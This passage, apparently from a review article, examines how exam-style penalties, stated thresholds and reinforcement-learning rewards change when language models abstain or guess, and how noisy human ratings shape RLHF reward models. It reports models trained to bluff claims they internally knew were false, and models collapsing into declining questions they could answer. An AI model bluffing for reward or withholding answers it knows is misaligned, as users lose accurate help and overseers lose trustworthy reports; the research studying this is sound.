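A model that abstains often can also withhold correct answers. Moon asked each model separately whether its answer was correct, adjusted the estimates to match the model's actual accuracy, and had software compare them with the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the models answered 46% of the questions this way and got 71% of those right. When they decided for themselves whether to abstain, with the "I abstain" line, they answered only 7%.

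The software is built to follow the threshold, but it depends on good estimates. At the 75% threshold, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. When Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of trivia questions and applied them to a more obscure set, the software did worse at 75% than it would have by declining every question.

### Larger models and stated thresholds

Moon's results may not hold for frontier models. Moon gave the finished versions of the four small models 200 questions from a cleaned-up edition of SimpleQA, and none abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at a 75% threshold. But the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more at higher thresholds. In three families of open models, the larger model also made better use of a stated probability.

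Results from two mid-sized models suggest that the ability develops in steps, since both could apply the rule to a probability in the prompt but hardly applied it to their own answers. When Moon supplied the probability, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, far above the small models' 0.037. But with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by only 3.4 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 points for Phi-4.

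Earlier tests of larger models, which Moon summarises, gave mixed results. Kumaran and colleagues found that large models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o declined 47% even at a threshold of 10%, where almost any answer with some basis is worth giving. In RiskEval, another test with stated penalties, abstention stayed nearly flat as the penalties changed. Most likely, frontier models adjust in the right direction but often abstain at the wrong rate for the threshold. An evaluator can check this by reporting abstention at several thresholds, together with the model's accuracy on the questions it answered. A single abstention rate can't distinguish a careful model from one that abstains just because the prompt mentions abstaining.

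### Six exam schemes and 31 models

Penalties could also change which models rank highest. *Check The Scoreboard* (August 2026) tested this with six marking schemes from education, 31 models and 1,000 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks. The schemes included formula scoring (called negative marking in the paper) and confidence-based marking.

The other four require more than one answer or probability. In elimination scoring, the model names the options it thinks are wrong and loses all credit if it names the right one. A variant deducts a full point for that mistake. In point allocation, the model gives a probability for every option and receives a Brier score. In answer-until-correct marking, the model is told when it is wrong and tries again, earning less with each attempt.

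The table shows how closely each scheme's ranking of the models matches their ranking by accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions. A value of 1 would mean the rankings are identical.

| Scheme | Correlation with the accuracy ranking |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, with reworded instructions | 0.93 |
| Formula scoring | 0.94 |
| Confidence-based marking | 0.95 |
| Point allocation | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | 0.86 |
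| Elimination, with or without the penalty | 0.80 |

Formula scoring and confidence-based marking changed the order of the models no more than rewording the instructions did. This is only weak evidence that penalties don't matter, because 23 of the 31 models got at least 95% of the ARC questions right and so had little to be unsure about. Formula scoring also gives a model with any knowledge no reason to abstain, and if no model abstains, it ranks them the same way accuracy does.

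Scores on MMLU, a harder test of college subjects with four options per question, illustrate this. GPT-5 got 93.8% right under accuracy scoring. If it had answered every question equally well under formula scoring, it would have scored 0.938 − 0.062/3, or about 0.917, which is close to its actual score of 0.920. The same calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 0.823, but it scored only 0.767 and fell from 15th place to 24th. Changes in the prompt may account for some of that loss. Apart from that, the model seems to have left blank questions it would probably have got right, as some exam candidates do.

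Cohere's Command R+ abstained the most on all three benchmarks, while the GPT models rarely abstained. Models generally abstained more and stated less confidence on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, so they responded to difficulty.

The schemes that changed the models' ranking more also tested other skills. Llama 3.1 70B got 88.5% of the ARC questions right but scored zero on point allocation, probably because it failed to write its probabilities in the required format. Answer-until-correct marking often best predicted which models people prefer on LLM Arena, a site where users vote between replies, but users may well vote for a confident falsehood.

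### A benchmark that subtracts errors

Results differ when the penalty is larger and the questions are harder. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites Kalai and colleagues' argument as a reason for penalising wrong guesses. Its benchmark covers factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The headline score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. This amounts to a 1-point penalty and a 50% threshold.

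When the company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. The article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business* gives figures for two of the models that Kalai and colleagues tested. Gemini 3 Pro got 54% of questions right, and 88% of its remaining replies were wrong answers (its hallucination rate). Claude Opus 4.5 got 43% right, with a hallucination rate of 58%. Gemini was therefore wrong on about 40% of all questions and Opus on about 33%. Subtracting these errors from the correct answers reduces Gemini's lead from 11 percentage points to about 4.

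Models have improved a lot since then. In spring 2026, the highest accuracy listed by Artificial Analysis was GPT-5.5's 57%. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. An October revision had already removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores.

A net score of 67 with 79% accuracy means that Fable 5.2 got about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, was third at 8%. Kalai and colleagues had argued that it can be easier for a small model to identify its limits. A model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori,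 while one with a little has to work out whether it has enough to answer.

The hallucination rate is a poor target on its own, because a model that declines every question scores 0%. Combining it with accuracy can also go wrong. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) lists the weights in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models. Accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10%, and the share of non-correct replies that avoid a wrong answer counts for 5%. Including the second measure is a real change, since Kalai and colleagues had complained that measures of hallucination rarely reach the main leaderboards.

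Rewarding abstentions as a share of the questions a model doesn't get right can lower its score for a correct answer. A model that gets 79 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 9 earns 10 × 0.79 + 5 × 9/21, or 10.04 points. If it had correctly answered one of the questions it declined, it would earn 10 × 0.80 + 5 × 8/20, or 10.00. The total falls because the model has one fewer abstention to offset its 12 errors. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones avoids this problem.

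### Can a model choose to abstain?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the explanation from incentives. They argue that a language model always computes a next word and has no internal means of withholding one, so it doesn't choose between guessing and abstaining, and no scoring rule can make it choose well. On their view, low probabilities show only that the training text had few similar passages, not that the model recognises that a fact is missing. They describe abstention as "a learned linguistic pattern" that appears when a prompt resembles cases in the training text where someone declined to answer.

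A model must continue the text it is given, but it can abstain by continuing with "I don't know."

The evidence is against Ackermann and Emanuilov's more serious claim, that nothing inside the model indicates when it should abstain. Kumaran and colleagues made Gemma 3 27B abstain far more or far less often by changing an internal signal of confidence. GPT-5-mini was also much more accurate on the SimpleQA questions it chose to answer than on those it had declined, so it was not declining at random. Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that it was only detecting topics with little training text, but a signal that predicts errors this well can guide abstention whether or not it counts as knowledge.

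Moon's results support a weaker version of their view. In small models, abstention did behave largely like a phrase triggered by the right cue, since mentioning abstention had a very large effect and the threshold had almost none. This cannot be true of models that decline more often as the stakes rise.

Ackermann and Emanuilov also tested a "Licensing Oracle", a program that checks each of a model's proposed answers against a database and blocks any it can't confirm. The program let no false answers through on questions about American rivers and about philosophers. They conclude that only an outside check can eliminate hallucination. But a program that approves only answers matching a correct database would stop false answers from any source, including a person guessing at random. Its success therefore doesn't show why the model made errors, and it can't help with questions the database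 doesn't cover.

The two sides disagree less about pretraining than the title suggests. Kalai and colleagues also hold that a calibrated pretrained model will produce falsehoods about rare facts, however it is scored. Their argument about incentives applies after pretraining, when developers choose methods and decide which models to release.

The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting the consistency check, but not that any developer has rejected such a method for that reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained far more than o4-mini and scored lower on accuracy, so developers evidently weigh other things too. A more direct test of the incentive explanation would be to change the reward for abstaining during training and see whether the model then makes fewer false statements.

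## Training models with rewards for saying "I don't know"

A student who guesses on every exam question because the marking scheme rewards it can still say "I don't know" to a friend afterwards. A language model's guessing is harder to confine to scored questions, because each reward in training changes the same parameters that produce all its later replies. If developers reward guessing for thousands of training steps, the model may keep guessing when its answers aren't being scored.

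### How a reward shifts the balance

A common form of reinforcement learning samples several of a model's replies to the same question and scores them. It then adjusts the model to make replies that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose a model produces eight replies to one question: two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. If only correct answers earn a point, the average reward is 0.25. Wrong answers and abstentions are both 0.25 below the average, so training discourages them equally. *TruthRL* (2025) instead gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which makes the average −0.25. Abstentions are now 0.25 above the average and wrong answers 0.75 below it, so training encourages abstention.

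Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the strength of this push. If a is the probability that the model answers a question, the average push towards answering it is proportional to:

a(1 − a) × (average reward for answering − reward for abstaining)

The second part compares the expected score from answering with the score from abstaining, as a rational exam candidate would. The first part, the probability of answering times the probability of abstaining, has no human counterpart. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% or 99% of the time. If a model always answers, there are no abstentions to reward during training, so even a huge penalty for wrong answers won't teach it to abstain.

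This happened to a small Granite model in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. The model abstained on 0.03% of open-ended maths questions before training, and on none after training with a reward that ranked abstention above a wrong answer. To get around this, the researchers first trained the model on example replies, 30% of which they had replaced at random with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of the questions, but it answered only 35% correctly, compared with 46% before any training.

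### Eleven models and a 100-point penalty

Training would be unnecessary if models adjusted their answers to a penalty stated in the prompt. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested whether they do, using 11 models current at the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The prompt offered "I don't know" for zero points, stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and asked for the reply with the best expected score. A fifth version stated no penalty.

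On MedQA, no model abstained on any of the 1,273 questions under any penalty, although the models got between 6% and 36% wrong. With a 25-point penalty, even the best model would average 0.94 − 0.06 × 25, or −0.56, so it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Abstention on GSM8K also stayed close to zero. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that a question about two salaries was ambiguous and drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply. It then wrote "But if forced to choose..." and gave a wrong figure, although the prompt did not require it to choose.

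Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none. Their GPQA results weaken that conclusion. GPT-4o abstained on 5% of questions with no penalty and 21% with a 100-point penalty, while DeepSeek-Chat went from 2% to 11%. The four newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA also abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Prompts can therefore change how often a model abstains, but in these tests the change was too small.

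### Reinforced Hesitation

Mohamadi and colleagues then built the same scoring rule into the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate copy of the model for each penalty.

The first test used Qwen3-1.7B and logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a 1-point penalty, it got under 2% wrong, and it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.

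They also trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics:

| Penalty in training | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

The 1-point penalty prevented nearly half the errors and reduced the number of correct answers by less than one per 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 points prevented only another 2.5 errors per 100 problems and reduced the number of correct answers by 19. The increase is still worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

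The 1-point model had learned to decline problems it was likely to get wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the model trained without a penalty solved 34% of the problems that the 1-point model mostly declined, compared with 88.5% of all problems.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on varying penalties and stated the current penalty in each prompt, but the model didn't learn to weigh penalties in general. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a fixed-penalty model generally needs retraining when the penalty for an error changes.

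### Paying for abstention

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (January 2026) kept the penalty at 1 point and varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is r, answering is better when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The paper reports results for Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
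|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

At −0.5, even a blind guess earns as much as abstaining, so it makes sense that neither model abstained. Granite's behaviour changed abruptly once the confidence needed to justify answering passed its overall accuracy of about 47%. Qwen was more accurate to begin with and changed more gradually. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

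Instead of training the answering model, a developer can train a second component to decide which of its answers to release. In October 2026, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, using trivia questions and confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. When the prompt stated the threshold, the untrained model answered 79% of the questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. Four versions of reinforcement learning lowered the share of questions answered to between 28% and 46%, and the error rate on those answers to between 22% and 31%. The differences between the four versions were inconclusive because they changed direction from one training run to another.

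The separate selector did better. It released answers to 31% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter, based on the original model's estimate of whether it was right, released answers to 20%, and 23% of those were wrong. But on NQ-Open, a second set of questions that the selector hadn't been trained on, 43% of the released answers were wrong, and the system scored slightly worse than one that always abstains.

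Terven and colleagues also found that raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% cut coverage by about two points, whether or not the training reward had depended on that threshold. The model's response to the threshold therefore didn't come from tying the reward to it.

### Rewarding stated confidence

Developers can also train models with a version of confidence-based marking. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR, in which the model always gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out as:

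p² − (q − p)²

The model earns the most on average when its stated confidence, q, equals p, the chance that its answer is right. Its average reward is then p², which rises with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If its best guess has a 10% chance of being right, stating 10% confidence earns 0.01 on average, while stating 100% loses 0.80. The model can therefore give an uncertain guess with low confidence instead of bluffing or withholding it.

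The reward must include a point for correctness, because otherwise a model could get a perfect Brier score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. They compared RLCR with ordinary training that rewards only correct answers, and tested both on six other datasets, including trivia, science and mathematics. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

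| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on its training task with little loss of accuracy. On other datasets, the error still averaged 21 points, which is large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. A successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the Brier reward and also uses the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning.

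Someone still has to decide how confident an RLCR model must be for its answer to be used. Mohamadi and colleagues trained an RLCR model on their mathematics problems and discarded answers whose stated confidence fell below the threshold for each penalty. With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, the RLCR model nearly matched Reinforced Hesitation. With a 10-point penalty, both got under 3% of the problems wrong, but the RLCR model got 43% right and the Reinforced Hesitation model 63%, because many of the RLCR model's correct answers had a stated confidence below 91% and were discarded. However, the same RLCR model could be used at every penalty, while Reinforced Hesitation needed a new model for each.

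### Collapse into always abstaining

Granite's 100% abstention is an example of collapse, the most extreme failure of these rewards. *KARL* (2026) reports collapse under the same 1, 0, −1 reward that *TruthRL* used. Once the model abstains in every sampled reply, all the scores are equal and learning stops.

Sometimes the scoring rule favors abstaining on every question. Mohamadi and colleagues' medical model, trained with a 10-point penalty for wrong answers, declined more than 99% of the MedMCQA questions. With that penalty, answering was worthwhile only at about 91% confidence or higher, and none of their medical models reached 91% accuracy even on the questions they chose to answer.

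Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found that training can make a model stop answering questions even when the scoring rule favors answering them. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. On 500 easy questions that the model could reliably answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

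The hard questions caused the collapse. The model uses the same parameters for easy and hard questions, so training it not to answer hard ones also made it less likely to answer easy ones. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

The collapse is also hard to reverse. Developers often add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove for a simplified model that this pull weakens by the same factor, a(1 − a), as the reward. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, also collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 steps to recover. As the model stops answering, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the model will appear to improve steadily to a developer who watches only the average reward.

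Collapse is not inevitable. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small Qwen model on school maths, which it initially got right about 70% of the time. At that accuracy, answering is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is no more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 points. The model collapsed in two runs with a penalty of about 9 points. In one run with a penalty of about 3 points, it kept answering, probably because its accuracy improved during training while it was still trying to answer.

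*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) is a more surprising exception. It gives the same reward for expressing uncertainty as for a correct answer, so a model could earn the maximum reward by declining every question. But Qwen3-8B, trained with a moderate penalty for departing from its original behaviour, abstained on only 55% of PopQA questions and kept its original accuracy. When a model is almost certainly right, abstaining adds almost nothing to its expected reward, so even a moderate penalty can keep it answering.

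Che and colleagues' solution is to require an answer and a confidence estimate for every training question, and to apply a confidence threshold only when people use the model. Trained this way, their 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal activity and did not test whether the model could state it in words. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) keeps abstention in training but sets its reward for each question according to how often the model could already answer it, and adds a correction when the model declines too much.

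### Lost correct answers in models and exams

Exam candidates also skip questions they could have got right, but the comparison with models depends on the marking rule. Under the rule in Baldiga's experiment, a 20% chance of being right was enough to justify answering. Participants would have got about two in five of their skipped questions right, so they skipped too many.

Qwen-3-4B lost more correct answers, but its abstentions were better justified. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, its correct and wrong answers on MedMCQA each fell by 17 percentage points from their levels before training. It would therefore have got about half of the newly declined questions right, below the 65% the rule required for answering. The abstentions were consistent with the reward, so a developer who wants to keep more of the correct answers would need to change the reward.

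Che and colleagues' collapsed model is the counterpart of the over-cautious candidate, but it is far more extreme and has a different cause. Baldiga's participants skipped fewer than three of 20 questions on average, partly because some of them disliked risk. Dislike of risk can't explain the model's behaviour, because its training maximises only its average score. The model also needs a different remedy. Chilean candidates skipped less after the exam dropped its penalty for wrong answers, but a new reward would barely change a collapsed model at first, because the model gives almost no answers for the reward to reinforce.

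Some of the lost answers can be recovered without retraining. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each mathematics problem that a model declined to a model trained with a smaller penalty. They used a chain of four models, from the 10-point penalty down to the 1-point one. The chain got 88.5% of the problems right, the same as the model trained without a penalty, but got 6.9% wrong, compared with 11.4% for that model.

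### When the questions look different

Abstention learned on one kind of question may weaken on another. Mohamadi and colleagues tested their medical models on MedQA, whose questions describe a patient at length (typically 114 words, compared with 11 for MedMCQA). The model trained with a 1-point penalty abstained on 46% of MedMCQA questions but only 24% of MedQA questions. MedQA was only slightly easier, as the model trained without a penalty got 52.5% right there and 50.1% on MedMCQA. With a 2-point penalty, abstention fell only from 79% on MedMCQA to 74% on MedQA, and with a 5-point penalty it was slightly higher on MedQA.

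The habit weakened in two of the three models, though only slightly in one of them, and didn't disappear in any. But the test was mild, because every prompt still offered "I don't know" as an option and stated the scoring rule, and Moon's results show how much mentioning abstention can matter. A stricter test would reword the training questions and leave out both the option and the rule, since most users include neither.

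### Does rewarded guessing spread?

Rewards can teach a model to bluff on the task it trains on. Bottman and Oblomkov had models judge whether a statement followed from a set of rules. Models received a fixed reward for claiming that the statement followed, even without a proof. A correct denial earned a larger reward but required a full supporting list. When the fixed reward was well above the average reward for attempting the list, the models almost stopped giving honest denials. Before training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to one model's internal activity. The classifier could still tell true cases from false ones after training, so the model had not lost the distinction. The researchers did not test whether the bluffing carried over to other tasks.

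There is little direct evidence of such spread, and the best comes from Damani and colleagues' table. Training on HotpotQA with a reward for correctness alone raised the calibration error on six other datasets from 40 to 46 points, while accuracy hardly changed. The same kind of training on mathematics raised it from 45 to 49 points on other subjects. These are modest increases in one base model, and they concern stated confidence, not willingness to answer. RLCR did much better on the other datasets, perhaps partly because its model practiced stating confidence during training, which the model rewarded only for correctness never had to do.

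*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions, and that adding invented maths problems with no solution to the training set reduces this effect. Kirichenko and colleagues saw a similar drop in abstention after reasoning training. Both results fit the idea that a habit of answering carries over to other questions. But training on solvable problems rewards solving them as well as guessing, so neither study isolates the effect of forced guesses.

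A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same questions, many of them too hard for it. One copy would have to answer every question, and the other would earn some credit for abstaining. Researchers would then compare how often each copy made things up on unrelated tasks, using prompts that didn't mention scores or abstention.

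## Forced choices by the people whose ratings train models

Developers cannot score advice or a short story against an answer key, so they often use a reward model trained on people's choices between two replies. These raters are answering opinion questions, so the survey research applies to them directly. They usually face a forced choice. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that guidelines for raters typically rule out ties, and that no substantial preference dataset with human-labelled ties existed at the time.

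### From a pick to a reward

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives each reply a score r. It assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one reply to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

The reward model learns the scores that make the raters' picks most probable. If 75% of raters prefer one reply to another, its score is 1.1 higher, and if they split evenly, the scores are equal. Random picks between two equally good replies therefore do little harm, because on average they lead the model to score the replies equally.

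Often, though, one reply is better and most people barely respond to the difference. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that when an average user doesn't reject both replies, they pick a reply with a perfect accuracy score over a similar one scoring 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time.

Suppose 100 raters compare reply A, which is short and correct, with reply B, which is longer and contains a subtle error. Twenty notice the error and pick A. If the other 80 flip coins, A gets about 60 votes and the learned gap is 0.41 in A's favour. The random votes shrink the gap, but A still correctly ranks above B.

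If the 80 instead share a habit of picking the longer reply 70% of the time, A gets 20 + 24 = 44 votes, and the gap is 0.24 in favour of B. The ranking reverses once they pick the longer reply more than 62.5% of the time. Hiring more raters averages out random guesses but doesn't correct a shared habit. The arithmetic is the same if the raters favour B because it sounds more confident rather than because it is longer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tendency of longer answers to look more helpful among the common errors in preference data.

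To measure the effect of noise, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed some of the labels in a public set of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. Randomly reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap in a small reward model, while a larger model required about 33% for the same drop. In the small model, the correlation between score and response length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed, perhaps because subtler qualities are harder to learn from noisy labels.

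Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners changed 23% of the small model's preferences, while reversing them on the closest 30% changed 40%. Raters who guess at random on close pairs would change fewer preferences than this, because they would get half of the labels right.

### Missing preferences and noisy ones

The signs of a non-attitude used earlier to test models come from *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper about human raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) sort raters' responses into four kinds. A non-attitude carries no information about what the rater values. A constructed preference, which the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, carries some. A measurement artifact comes from misreading the task or the scale. A genuine preference carries the most information, even if the rater's view is not fully settled.

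Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling them apart by checking whether a rater responds consistently when an item is repeated later, when it is reworded, when a pair is shown in reverse order, and when other items ask about the same value. These tests don't detect when raters interpret a question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can still be consistent in their responses.

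They applied two of the tests to existing datasets, both of which use 100-point ratings instead of forced choices. In PRISM, where people rate chatbots' replies, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone had given the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another was rating a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could seem either balanced or evasive, and gave it 87 and then 54.

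The 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues classified only inconsistent ratings. They also based their classifications partly on content, counting inconsistent ratings of a greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't imagine a stable preference about it. But the rater may have thought the greeting was fine every time and not known what number to give it. The same person would presumably pick the greeting every time if asked to choose between it and an insult.

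In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. For three pairs of requests that differed only in wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. In one pair, a question about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters gave ratings that far apart, but the average ratings were almost identical, at 48 and 49. In another, a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of raters did, and the averages were 80 and 65. Averaging over raters removed the inconsistency in the first pair but not in the second, where the change in wording moved people's ratings in the same direction.

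Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the effect of leaving out inconsistent raters. They measured each rater's inconsistency by comparing the spread of the person's scores within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread in random selections of that person's scores. They then simulated panels of five raters that decided by majority whether each request was harmful. Leaving out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of requests, and they report that it moved the average rating by 13.2 points out of 100.

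The second figure is the gap in average harm ratings between the more consistent half of the raters, who gave higher ratings, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. The measure also treats any spread in a rater's scores within a theme as inconsistency, even though a rater who gives a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 may be judging well. And if nearly every request in a theme scores close to 100, the scores can't vary much, so high ratings and apparent consistency will tend to go together. The choice of raters affects which requests count as harmful, but the excluded raters may have had real opinions. On average, raters' scores varied less within a theme than random selections did, so most people were not answering at random.

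Wu tested more directly whether raters keep track of their own choices. Fifty people compared pairs of replies. Four times per person, Wu presented the rejected reply on the next page as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. They didn't object in 91% of cases. However, they could no longer see the other reply, and some of their justifications described the reply they had actually picked, so not all of them had lost track of their preference.

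Their picks also matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If people always agreed on clear pairs and chose at random on the rest, only about 12% of the pairs would be clear. But differences in taste would also lower agreement, and researchers can distinguish them from a lack of preference only by asking the same person again.

### Ties, repeats and finer scales

People often call a tie when they are allowed to. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare replies from two unnamed models and can decline to pick a winner. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that 30% to 40% of the votes in three datasets from the site were draws. Draws were over a third more likely on the easiest questions and on the most objective ones, but hardly depended on how closely matched the two models were. A draw is therefore weak evidence that two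 models are equally capable. It can still be the right label for two replies, since two correct answers to an easy question are equally good.

The site also has a "both are bad" button. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, while ties did not change. If voters used both buttons merely to avoid deciding, there would be no obvious reason for only one to become more popular. A forced choice would have hidden the change, because it records a winner even when neither reply is acceptable.

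Paid raters have a stronger motive to satisfice than these volunteers do. If they are paid per comparison, they can save time by calling a tie without reading the replies, but they can also save time by simply picking the longer one, which adds a misleading label. The table again uses the 100 raters and counts a tie as half a vote for each reply.

| Format and behaviour | Votes for the better reply |
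|---|---|
| Forced choice; 80 raters flip coins | 60 |
| Forced choice; 80 raters pick the longer reply 70% of the time | 44 |
| Tie option; the same 80 call a tie | 60 |
| Tie option; 10 of the 20 who would have noticed the error also call a tie | 55 |

Even if half of the careful raters become lazy, the tie option does better here than a forced choice with a shared habit, but worse than one with honest coin flips. A developer could find out which case applies by giving the tie option to a random half of its raters and checking whether ties increase towards the end of a session, as "don't know" answers do in surveys.

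Some indirect evidence suggests that raters who are allowed to call ties don't do so just to save work. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared 100 pairs using four labels, two of them for ties. They called ties roughly half the time, and all three chose the same label for 70 of the pairs. They would not have agreed so often about which pairs were tied if they had called ties to save work. However, they had a detailed protocol, and crowdworkers may behave differently.

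Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option without penalizing raters who use it. They also suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with each repeat appearing at least 20 items after the original. At 5%, this would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats can expose careless raters, but they are a poor way to tell a weak preference from none. A rater who prefers A 75% of the time has a 62.5% chance of giving the same answer twice, so they would match on about 12 or 13 of 20 repeated pairs. A rater who chooses at random would match on 10 on average, and on 13 or more about 13% of the time. This distinction matters because Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a 75% preference is worth training on.

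Asking raters how strongly they prefer a reply could also limit the damage from near-ties. Suppose "clearly better" counts as 0.9 of a vote for the chosen reply and 0.1 for the other, and "slightly better" counts as 0.6 and 0.4. If the 20 careful raters choose "clearly better" and the 80 with the habit choose "slightly better", the better reply gets about 55 votes instead of 44. This works only if raters who can't tell the replies apart say their preference is slight, and the erratic scores in PRISM suggest that some raters use fine scales carelessly.

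### Confident replies and admissions of ignorance

If raters favour confident replies over admissions of uncertainty, their ratings affect the honesty of the models trained on them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score replies for overall quality and another mark specific faults. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. When the researchers told models to write more assertively, crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors. However, the tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, so a refusal usually meant the model had failed to do a job it could have done, and raters were right to mark it down.

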